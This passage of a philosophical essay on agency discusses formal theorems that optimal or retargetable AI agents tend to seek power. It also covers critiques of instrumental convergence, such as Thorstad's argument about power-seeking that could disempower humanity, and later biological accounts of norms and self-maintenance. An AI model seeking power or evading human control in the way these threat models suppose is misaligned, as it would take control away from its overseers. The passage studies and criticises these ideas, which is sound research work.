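Turner and colleagues look for a symmetry so that their result doesn't depend on one such choice. For each policy, they record how often the agent visits each state, with later visits counting for less. One set of options contains a copy of another if swapping the names of some states, in pairs, turns every record in the second set into a record in the first. At the fork, swapping Right with Left and R1 with L1 turns the route to the refuge into the route to L1, so Left's options contain a copy of Right's. The reverse isn't true, because Left has three routes and Right has only one. If the options after one action contain a copy of those after another,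 and no third action leads to either group, the first action tends to be optimal for "most" reward functions.

"Most" here refers to a count of the ways rewards can be assigned to the ends. Rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the four ends in 24 ways. The 4 goes to a barren end in 18 of them and to R1 in the other 6. Turner and colleagues prove that whatever rewards we start with, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. This count gives every rearrangement equal weight, but the researchers acknowledge that some may be more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

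If the agent maximises only its long-run average reward, the symmetry is easier to find, because only the states where it can end up have to match, not the routes to them. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, at a moment when going left means running into a ghost. Dying leads to one final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes within reach. Staying alive is therefore the better choice under most reward functions, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's score.

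At the fork, however, the same theorem favours starvation, because the creature can starve in three places and survive in only one. If we instead describe starvation as a single state that follows all three barren ends, each side has one final state and the theorem favours neither. Both descriptions cover the same outcomes, so the prediction depends on how finely we divide them up.

The more powerful position is also not always the best one to move to. In one example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. But the first action is optimal for only a third of the reward functions drawn, because for the rest it is a detour.

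The definition also exaggerates what bounded agents can do, because it counts policies they couldn't find, as if the woman at the safe could enter the right code. In another example from Turner and colleagues, one choice leads to two end states that are easy to find. Another leads to three, but two of those require one particular action out of 10^(10^10). A perfect planner has more power after the second choice, but an agent that learns by trial and error has more after the first, because it will almost certainly never find the two hidden end states. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version of power based on the best policy the agent knows instead of the optimal one.

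### Rules that can be retargeted

The argument doesn't require systems to choose optimally, and few real ones do. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, consider any decision rule with a setting, such as a reward function or a number on a dial. A rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if some rearrangement turns every setting that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. They prove that if a rule is retargetable in this way, at least as many rearrangements of any setting favour B as favour A. If n rearrangements each do this, and no two of them ever produce the same setting, at least n times as many favour B as favour A.

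At the fork, let A be the refuge and B the three barren ends. A creature that always goes to the end with the highest number is retargetable, and so is one that always goes to the end with the lowest, because we can swap R1's number with that of any barren end. As we saw, we can't determine which of these rules a creature follows by experimenting on its choices, but we can predict that it will probably go Left under either. But a creature that goes Right whatever its setting is not retargetable, and counting the ends doesn't help us predict what it will do.

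We also need to know what the setting applies to, because two retargetable systems with the same options can tend to do opposite things. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player can initially go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose every first action except going down leads to death. If the setting assigns a value to each action, and the system takes the highest-valued one, it will probably die, because four times as many rearrangements of those values favour a fatal action as favour going down. If the setting assigns values to later outcomes instead, the system will probably go down, because far more outcomes are possible for a player who is still alive.

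A system's competence matters too. DQN, an early learning algorithm, doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room of this game, so no change in its rewards will make it leave. A better explorer can learn to fetch a key from the first room or a sword from another, whichever is worth more. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that learning algorithms will become more retargetable as they improve, and that most reward settings would eventually produce systems that seek power in the real world. They add that their results don't prove anyone will build such systems.

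### The missing facts about how a system decides

Turner himself has since objected to the idea that convergence comes from the options alone. A system's surroundings determine what it can do and what it must give up to do it, but which plan it picks also depends on its goals, its habits and how it searches for plans. Without some assumption about these, convergence doesn't follow. For example, nothing about the fork rules out the creature that always goes Right.

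Turner also distinguishes instrumental convergence, which is about the actions most goals would favour, from a claim that people often confuse with it. According to that claim, if a system has achieved something very difficult, and most of the plans that would have worked are dangerous, then the system probably used a dangerous one. Turner replies that this probability still depends on how the system chooses among plans that work.

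Suppose a hundred routes lead to the refuge and 99 of them cross a nest. A creature that picks a route at random has a 99 per cent chance of trampling the nest. A creature that avoids nests takes the remaining route if it can find it. We can predict the damage from the creature's success alone only if all hundred routes cross the nest.

Counting can be a good guide even if exceptions are possible. When someone closes a valve between two equal tanks of gas, we can be confident that each tank holds about half the particles, because hardly any arrangements are very uneven. She could in principle build a device that made the split uneven by opening and shutting the valve at the right moments, but we can be sure she hasn't without knowing her psychology. Counting works here because collisions mix the gas so thoroughly that we have good reason to treat its arrangements as about equally likely.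 To use the same argument for goals or plans, we need a similar reason to think that some process mixes them.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that we have one. He first separates the claim that certain things would raise the chance of achieving many different goals from the claim that many agents would pursue those things. Bostrom's statement combines the two. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent with several goals may refuse to sacrifice the others for something that would help with one. Even if many agents seek some power, we would need a further argument to show that they would seek enough to disempower humanity permanently, which is the danger that the thesis is supposed to establish.

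Thorstad then tests the counting argument by changing the options. In one example from Turner and colleagues, an agent can enter either of two rooms or a single shutdown state, and most reward functions favour the rooms. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, from which the agent can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If this prediction is right, adding a Dreamland is an easy way to make such agents harmless. One could reply that a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, but that means giving up counting states as a way to predict what agents do. The three barren ends at the fork raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

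His other objection is that the rearrangements of an agent's values may have little to do with the values it could easily have had. Suppose a man can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values these at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, most rearrangements favour a crime. But he isn't lucky to be law-abiding, and adding crimes to the list doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

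This shows that a majority of rearrangements is not a probability. It doesn't show that an artificial agent's values will be as secure as Thorstad's, and he relies on the agent being able to learn values reasonably well, if imperfectly. The disagreement is therefore about how training shapes values, and we can't settle it by examining the options. Thorstad also cites Dmitri Gallow, who finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open but argues that disempowering people might not help them do so, since it could leave them with fewer others to interact with.

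### Means that an end makes necessary

We can predict more if we know the end. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, applies Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, or necessity given some end. Wood doesn't have to be level, but a carpenter who wants to make a bed has to give it a stable and roughly horizontal surface. Fourie regards AI systems as artefacts like the bed, with ends that people impose through design, training and use. Given such an end, a system's surroundings may make certain means necessary, including means that nobody specified. For example, a system that must plan far ahead where resources are scarce may have to acquire resources.

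A step is necessary for an end if every path to that end includes it. At the fork, going Right is necessary for reaching R1, and going Left is necessary for reaching L1, L2 or L3. Left is therefore necessary for three of the four ends, which is why it won three quarters of the draws. Fourie suggests shortening the time over which a system plans, which also makes sense at the fork. If the creature's end is to have a move available after one step, it can go either way, but if it must still have one after two steps, it has to go Right.

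A means is more often useful than strictly necessary. A builder can use stone instead of brick, and a system that could use more computers may manage with the ones it has. Fourie says some instrumental goals follow necessarily from the end, the time available and the surroundings, but this is true only if nothing else would achieve the end. Even then, a system may not pursue what it needs to succeed. A lamp needs electricity to shine but does nothing to obtain it. Fourie also accepts that some behaviour of this kind arises by accident, as when Aristotle's man goes to the market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money.

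### Competence at many goals

We can ask what a system must be like to achieve many different goals, rather than what most goals would favour. A taxi driver who can reach almost any address in a city must know its streets, and we can conclude this without knowing where her next passenger wants to go. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a precise version of this in *General agents contain world models*.

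In their set-up, a goal is to bring about one of a set of states or actions, either now, at the next step or eventually. Several such goals can form a sequence, and the agent may have a choice of sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of stages in its longest sequence. A robot, for example, might have to either repair a machine in ten steps or find an engineer, which is a goal of depth 10. An agent is a policy that takes the history so far and a goal, and gives an action. It is a bounded agent, with depth n and failure rate δ, if for every goal up to depth n

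chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance

So if δ is 0.1 and the best possible policy would succeed half the time, the agent must succeed at least 45 per cent of the time. The definition requires only this competence, not consistent preferences or any particular inner workings.

The theorem is about the chance P that a given action in one state leads to another. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who has the agent's policy can estimate every such chance, with an error no greater than

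√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

provided that n is greater than 1. They call the full set of estimates a world model. The proof also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its probabilities don't change over time, that the agent sees the whole state, that its policy involves no chance, and that it can get from any state to any other. The fork fails the last condition, because nothing leads back from a barren end.

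Suppose that something always carries the creature back to Start, and that it slips on the ice a quarter of the time, as before. Richens and colleagues recover the probabilities by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. We might ask the creature either to slip on at least 30 of its next 100 attempts to go Right or to slip on fewer than 30, and to show its choice by its first action. A competent creature will choose fewer than 30, since it can expect about 25 slips. If we change the number to 20, it will choose at least 20. We can estimate roughly how slippery the ground is from the number at which its choice switches.

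If P is 0.75 and δ is 0.1, the greatest possible error is about 0.09 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 51 and about 0.02 for one that can handle depth 1,001. Even an agent that fails often must have an accurate model if it can handle very deep goals. But an agent needn't know much about rare events. If P is 0.001 and δ is still 0.1, the greatest possible error at depth 1,001 is about 0.0015, which is larger than P.

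The result requires depth. Richens and colleagues also consider agents that are optimal at goals they must achieve in the very next step, and prove that such an agent's policy gives no information about the size of the probabilities. It may show which action works better, but not how well either works.

In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents didn't meet the definition because they failed completely at some goals. But the recovered models were accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that the definition is stricter than it needs to be, at least in a small artificial world. The theorem shows that the policy contains the information in the model, but not whether the agent uses it to plan.

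This definition describes an agent without giving it an objective of its own. The goal is an input to the policy, like an address given to a driver, and changing it doesn't change the agent. The definition resembles an availability account in that it depends on the range of things the system can bring about. But it still needs a list of goals, because without one the agent would have nothing to be competent at, and it doesn't cover what the agent does when nobody supplies a goal. We can therefore infer a good deal from the agent's competence about what it must have learned, but we can't predict what it will do next.

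### What a system can affect and what it aims at

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed treating agency as three separate components: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. A system's affordances are the actions it can take and how much it can change by taking them. The researchers separated the components because, if each can vary without the others, engineers might build an AI system that understands a great deal but has few ways to act and no goals of its own, and use it to explain things and answer questions.

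The fork example supports separating affordances from goals to some extent. A gate across Left would remove three of the creature's paths without changing what it wants, and coming to like barren places would change what it wants without adding a path. But affordances are harder to separate from intelligence. Learning the code would let the woman at the safe open the door reliably without giving her any more keys to press.

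## Can a system succeed or fail if it has no objective?

If the woman at the safe enters six digits and the door stays shut, she has failed, because she wanted to open it. If she had only been checking that the keys worked, the same outcome would have been a success. The paths open to her are the same in both cases. Some philosophers and biologists argue that an agent must be able to succeed or fail by a norm of its own, and the available paths alone don't seem to provide one.

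### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions, which they consider jointly necessary and sufficient:

- **Individuality:** The system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, so no observer has to draw the line.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** The system is an active source of its interaction with its surroundings.
- **Normativity:** The system regulates this interaction by a norm of its own, so the interaction can go well or badly for it.

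The second condition is hard to state exactly. Barandiaran and colleagues considered saying that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, but a gliding bird acts while the wind supplies most of the energy. They also considered measuring statistically how much the system and its environment influence each other. But a person who dives off a cliff interacts with gravity and the air in almost the same way as a person who falls off it. The difference is that the diver changed the conditions of the interaction by jumping. They therefore ask whether a system repeatedly makes such changes itself. A defender of an availability account can accept this test, since the diver could have stayed on the cliff.

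They support the third condition with the example of Parkinson's tremors. The patient is an individual and her body produces the movement, but we don't count the tremor as something she does. They think this is because no norm of hers directs it.

However, we can explain the tremor without norms, because the patient can't simply stop it. O'Shaughnessy's idle tongue movement helps separate the two explanations. It also seems to follow no norm, but the person can stop it once she notices it. If it is something she does, her control over it matters more than a norm. Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent relative to a particular interaction, so the norms she follows when she does other things don't count here.

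Some concepts of agency require no norm. Moss (2024), in *Concepts of Agency*, describes a range of concepts that Okasha distinguishes. The minimal concept requires only that the force behind an activity be internal, while the maximal one requires the activity to express a prior mental intention. Norms become a requirement somewhere between the two. An availability account could use a concept close to the minimal one, but a wind-up toy also moves by an internal force, so the account would have to exclude the toy for having no alternatives.

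### Why the paths don't contain a norm

A norm ranks what a system might do as better or worse. The simplest norm for the creature at the fork would divide its four paths into successes and failures. There are 16 ways to do this, or 14 if each group must contain at least one path, and the layout is the same under all of them.

Only the path to R1 lets the creature keep going, but that difference doesn't by itself give us a standard for success. A bomb that lasts for a century without going off has failed as a bomb. Before we can count lasting as success, we need a reason to judge the creature by whether it lasts. A viability kernel is the set of states from which a system can stay within certain limits, so it doesn't give us a reason why the system should stay within them.

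Adding a selection rule doesn't make success or failure possible either. If the rule sends the creature Left three quarters of the time, going Right the rest of the time isn't a failure. Barandiaran and colleagues observe that planets can't fail to follow the laws of nature. If a planet left its predicted orbit, astronomers would correct the prediction.

So if agents must be able to fail, the norm has to come from something besides the list of paths. It could come from natural selection, the way a system maintains itself, or its continued existence. None of these requires the system to represent a goal.

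### Selection history

Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump, so a silent heart that pumped well would not be failing. Mayr's comparison with a program similarly implies that a process fails if it doesn't reach the end that natural selection has built into the program.

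Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) discuss a well-known example in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*. A frog snaps at small black spots because such spots usually meant flies in its ancestors' surroundings. If it snaps at a lead pellet, it has made a mistake, and we can say so without supposing it has an idea of a fly.

Wright's formula needs some restriction. The pebbles on a beach are mostly hard because the waves have ground the soft ones to sand, so their hardness is there because it resists the waves. But a pebble that finally breaks hasn't failed at anything. We could exclude pebbles by requiring that the things selected reproduce and pass on their traits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert object that accounts based on selection don't apply to non-living systems or newly synthesised organisms, and that they make meaning depend on a system's past. Desmond's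 objection also applies here. A heart can fail without being an agent, and a selected response may likewise show only that a trait has a function, not that the organism is an agent.

The selection account also keeps the objective, since the frog's snapping is still for catching flies. It explains where this objective came from without assuming that the frog has it in mind.

### Self-maintaining organisation

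Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio look for the norm in how an organism currently works. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* describes their idea of "closure of constraints". A constraint channels a process, as a blood vessel channels the flow of blood. In a living thing, such constraints depend on one another and together produce and maintain the whole. For example, the vessels need the heart to supply their cells, and the heart needs the vessels. On this account, agency is the system's capacity to interact with its surroundings in ways that maintain this organisation.

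Barandiaran and colleagues' full definition is similar. It first requires a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if isolated. The network must also depend on conditions outside it. Finally, the system must change how it interacts with its surroundings in ways that help maintain some of its own processes. Whether a change keeps the network going or ends it does not depend on an observer.

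The definition doesn't mention a goal, so it isn't circular. But Barandiaran and colleagues say they use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably, at least for minimal cases, and they quote the philosopher Hans Jonas on metabolism: "'To be' is its intrinsic goal." They have therefore tried to derive an objective from a structure, and in this way an availability account could turn out to be a pursuit account.

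It is less clear that they succeed. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, finds a problematic ambiguity in how writers in this tradition define value and norms. One difficulty is the step from what a system needs to what it ought to do. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that because an organism would fall apart if it stopped working, there is something it ought to do for its own sake. But this moves from a claim about causes to a claim about a standard. We can accept that a cell will die without sugar and still ask why its death is a failure and not just an event.

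### Continued existence

Kolchinsky and Wolpert define semantic information, or information that matters to the system holding it, as the correlations between the system and its surroundings that help the system survive. Ordinary information theory measures only how strongly two things are correlated.

One way to test whether a system's information matters to its survival is to scramble the correlations between the system and its environment, then see whether it lasts less long. Suppose some birds have hidden food in a forest and remember where. If we moved each bird to a random forest, its memories would no longer match the hiding places, and more birds would die within a year. If we swapped rocks between fields, they would crumble no sooner. A hurricane, unlike a rock, needs a steady supply of energy, but it would last about as long over a different stretch of warm ocean. So birds have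 a lot of information that matters to their survival, while rocks and hurricanes have very little.

The comparison needs a viability function, which is a number for how far the system still exists. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy:

V = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x at the end of the chosen period. V is zero if the system is certain to be in one particular state, and it falls as the probability spreads over more states. The value of the information is then

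ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

We can calculate this for a modified fork. Suppose the food is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the creature starts out remembering which. If it finds the food, it ends up in a single living state. If it doesn't, it decays into one of 1,024 equally likely arrangements. With its memory intact, it always lives, so V is 0. If we scramble the memory, the creature lives half the time and V is −6, so its one bit of memory raises its viability by 6 bits. If it also remembered 1,000 bits that could be scrambled without affecting its survival, only one of its 1,001 bits would be meaningful.

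Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information. The amount depends on where we draw the system's boundary, how long we watch, and which starting conditions we consider. They propose choosing all three to maximize the amount, which might let us detect agents automatically. This would partly answer the complaint that an observer has to decide what the agent is before measuring anything.

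However, they acknowledge that the scientist, not the system, determines the viability function. Negative entropy is also a doubtful measure of survival. If our starved creature froze solid in one particular position, a creature that always starved would have a V of 0, the same as one that always lived. They recognise that a system can have low entropy even when it cannot maintain itself. We could instead use the probability that the system is in a state where it can maintain itself, but then somebody has to list those states, which they say is extremely difficult even for *E. coli*.

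They defend their approach by distinguishing viability from utility. A viability function is defined for every physical system, from a rock to a galaxy, while a utility function usually suits only one situation. An agent nearly always has to keep existing to get much utility, so viability captures something that almost all utility functions share. They add that we may be able to derive the viability function objectively, for example from the attractors of the system and its surroundings.

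The first defence doesn't show that viability matters to the system, since we can also define a rock's distance from Paris, which doesn't matter to the rock. The second makes survival a useful means to most ends, but that doesn't automatically make it an end. The third is the most promising, but we would have to say which attractors count, because being dead is also a state that living things approach from many directions and don't leave.

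The scrambling test requires no objective only if we treat it as a measurement. We can measure how much a bird's memory contributes to its survival without saying that the bird aims to survive. But if we call the memory meaningful for the bird, we assume that survival matters to it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that assumption for autonomous agents, since they describe self-maintenance as an intrinsic goal.

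### From a rock to a rescuer

Comparing these accounts on some borderline systems shows where they disagree.

| | Does selection provide a norm? | Does self-maintenance provide one? | What would scrambling its information do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No | Almost nothing |
| Candle flame | No | Disputed | Probably almost nothing |
| Thermostat | Yes, if designers' choices count | No | Almost nothing to the thermostat itself |
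| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Reduce its chance of survival |
| Person who knowingly risks death | Sometimes | Disputed | Perhaps increase her chance of survival |

A candle flame is a problem for accounts based on self-maintenance. Its heat melts and vaporises wax, the vapour feeds the flame, and the rising hot air draws in oxygen. Each process depends on another and would stop without it. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, raises a similar difficulty about autocatalysis, in which the product of a reaction speeds up that reaction. He argues that non-living systems of this kind have the defining features of autopoiesis, an influential theory that treats living things as self-producing systems.

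A defender can reply that the flame doesn't regulate its interaction with its surroundings. When wax runs short, the flame shrinks and uses less wax, but this is just a direct effect of the shortage. *E. coli* can change how often it tumbles before its energy supply has changed. This seems a good way to separate them, but the bacterium can respond early because its receptors work separately from its metabolism, and for the same reason it will swim towards something it can't eat. Barandiaran and colleagues' own example is a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism, which fits their definition better than the receptor system does.

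A thermostat fails if the room gets too cold, but only because people wanted the room warm. Fulda calls such goals derivative. False temperature readings might cause the pipes in the house to freeze, but they wouldn't damage the thermostat itself.

Someone who knowingly risks death is the hardest case for any norm based on survival. Suppose a woman runs into a burning house because she knows a child is in the back bedroom. If we scrambled that knowledge, she might search a safer room and live. Her information may therefore have a negative viability value. Kolchinsky and Wolpert regard negative values as a sign of mistaken information or pathological behaviour, as in a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it. But the woman is right about the child, and if she gets him out and dies of her burns, she has done what she set out to do.

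Selection might explain why parents take such risks, since their children carry their genes, but it explains less well why the woman takes one for a stranger's child. Barandiaran and colleagues can accommodate her more easily because they allow norms that come from other self-sustaining forms of life, such as habits and social practices, and they don't require the threat an agent responds to be a threat to its existence. Barandiaran and Rama likewise connect particular goals, as means to ends, with maintaining a system's whole pattern of perceiving and acting, including its identity. So the woman might be maintaining her identity as someone who doesn't leave children in fires.

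That is a plausible description of why she goes in, but if she dies, the pattern ends with her. If the norm belongs instead to a community that outlives her, it no longer clearly derives from her own self-maintenance. It is simpler to say that her objective was to save the child. Survival may supply the norm for a bacterium, but people can act on norms that conflict with survival, so survival can't be the source of every norm.

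### Making constraints and anticipating change

Horibe and Suzuki try to identify which systems have norms of their own by asking where their constraints come from. In structural self-organisation, patterns form under constraints imposed from outside. In teleological self-organisation, the system generates the constraints itself by condensing its many small-scale details into a few large-scale variables, which in turn limit what the details can do. *E. coli*, for example, uses a rise in temperature as a sign that oxygen is about to run short, and turns down its respiration genes in advance.

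Horibe and Suzuki apply this to several systems. A rolling stone has no such loop. A Watt governor, which uses spinning weights to regulate a steam engine, has half of one, because the position of its arms constrains the valve but nothing condenses information. Large language models have the whole loop, but their designers specified the objective that shaped it, so they class these models as structural. A bacterium has minimal agency, and humans have the most.

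The distinction doesn't remove objectives, since Horibe and Suzuki think agents generate their own goals. It is unclear whether "generate" refers to how a system began or to how it keeps going. If chemists built a working cell from scratch, they would have designed its constraints, but the cell would then regenerate those constraints without help. Much of the evidence is also about lineages. *E. coli* can evolve to weaken the link between its responses to temperature and oxygen when experimenters reverse the usual pattern, but this shows that a population adjusts over generations, not that a single cell sets its own norms.

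Horibe and Suzuki also describe failure as a gap between the state a system anticipates and the state it gets. They argue that a system can remain an agent while handling this gap badly. In anxiety, for instance, a person keeps expecting threats even when none appear. But such a gap isn't always a failure. Someone who expects to miss her train but catches it is delighted to be wrong. To tell a pleasant surprise from a failure, we need to know what she wanted as well as what she expected.

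*A Matter of Time* also bases agency on anticipation, requiring an agent to adjust to what has not yet happened. It distinguishes agency from autonomy and open-endedness. A system is autonomous if it regenerates its own constraints while exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings, and open-ended if it can change the norms that define its future viability.

The paper argues that accounts based on compensation and viability, including Barandiaran and colleagues', are too permissive, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behaviour. This seems unfair to Barandiaran and colleagues, since a thermostat doesn't sustain its own processes and so doesn't meet their definition. Requiring anticipation as well does help to exclude the flame, which anticipates nothing. But in the biological cases the paper concentrates on, agency develops from an organisation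 that is already goal-directed, so anticipation adds to an objective rather than replacing it.

### Does calling a bacterium an agent explain anything?

In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) doubt that biologists need the concept of agency. They examine the view that every organism, even one without a nervous system, has a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They conclude that this view is theoretically unsound and not supported by current biology.

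The bacterium shows why their objection is hard to dismiss. Its receptors and methyl groups explain why it climbs a gradient of something it can't eat. Adding that it has failed to find food doesn't help us predict its next run.

Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, replies that DiFrisco and Gawne have chosen too broad a target. He agrees that the claim that mechanisms and selection can't explain agency is bold and should have to meet a high standard of proof. But a biologist can call organisms agents without making that claim. Chemists can explain everything an acid does by its molecules without concluding that there are no acids. DiFrisco and Gawne's objection therefore counts more against the explanatory claim than against the constitutive one. Still, "acid" is a useful category because it groups substances that behave alike, and "agent" should do something similar.

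Fulda thinks agency does require an objective. A cheetah chasing a gazelle would turn left if the gazelle jumped left, and right if it jumped right. An amoeba hunting smaller cells follows its prey in a similar way, though it has no legs or brain. The goal of catching prey accounts for all these cases, while a description of one animal's muscles accounts for only some. In Fulda's view, the accounts he compares are each incomplete. Moreno and Mossio show what agency consists of physically but not why we need goals to explain anything, while Denis Walsh's ecological account shows why we need goals but not the physical basis of agency. Fulda proposes using goals to describe the shared pattern of behaviour and closure of constraints to explain what produces it. His proposal works better for a cheetah than for *E. coli*, because one or two equations can often describe how the bacterium moves.

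Froese, Karelin and Ikegami extend this worry in *Making mind matter with irruption theory*. They ask what a man's wish to reach the top of a hill contributes if constraints in his body are enough to organise his climb. They propose that behaviour directed at an end must differ measurably, at least in principle, from behaviour that isn't. They speculate that pursuing an end makes the body's processes less predictable and so speeds up its production of entropy. Even if experimenters found such an effect, a sceptic could treat it as one more physiological fact, since many other things can make a body less predictable.

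Researchers still disagree about agency and purpose in living things. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026), DiFrisco maintains that agency is a psychological concept, and the article reports a worry that applying it to all living things suggests they have a hidden self-awareness. *Beyond Control* (2026) reports that, among researchers who agree that living things organise themselves, some consider purposiveness central to their approach, while others expect the mathematics of dynamical systems to replace it.

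If an experiment stopped bacteria from using an attractant, a cell whose swimming depends on its metabolism should stop climbing the attractant's gradient, while a cell that relies only on its receptors should continue. Someone who thinks self-maintenance determines what counts as success or failure can say that only the first cell has corrected a mistake. But a biochemist who knew both pathways could have predicted what each cell would do without deciding whether either had made a mistake.
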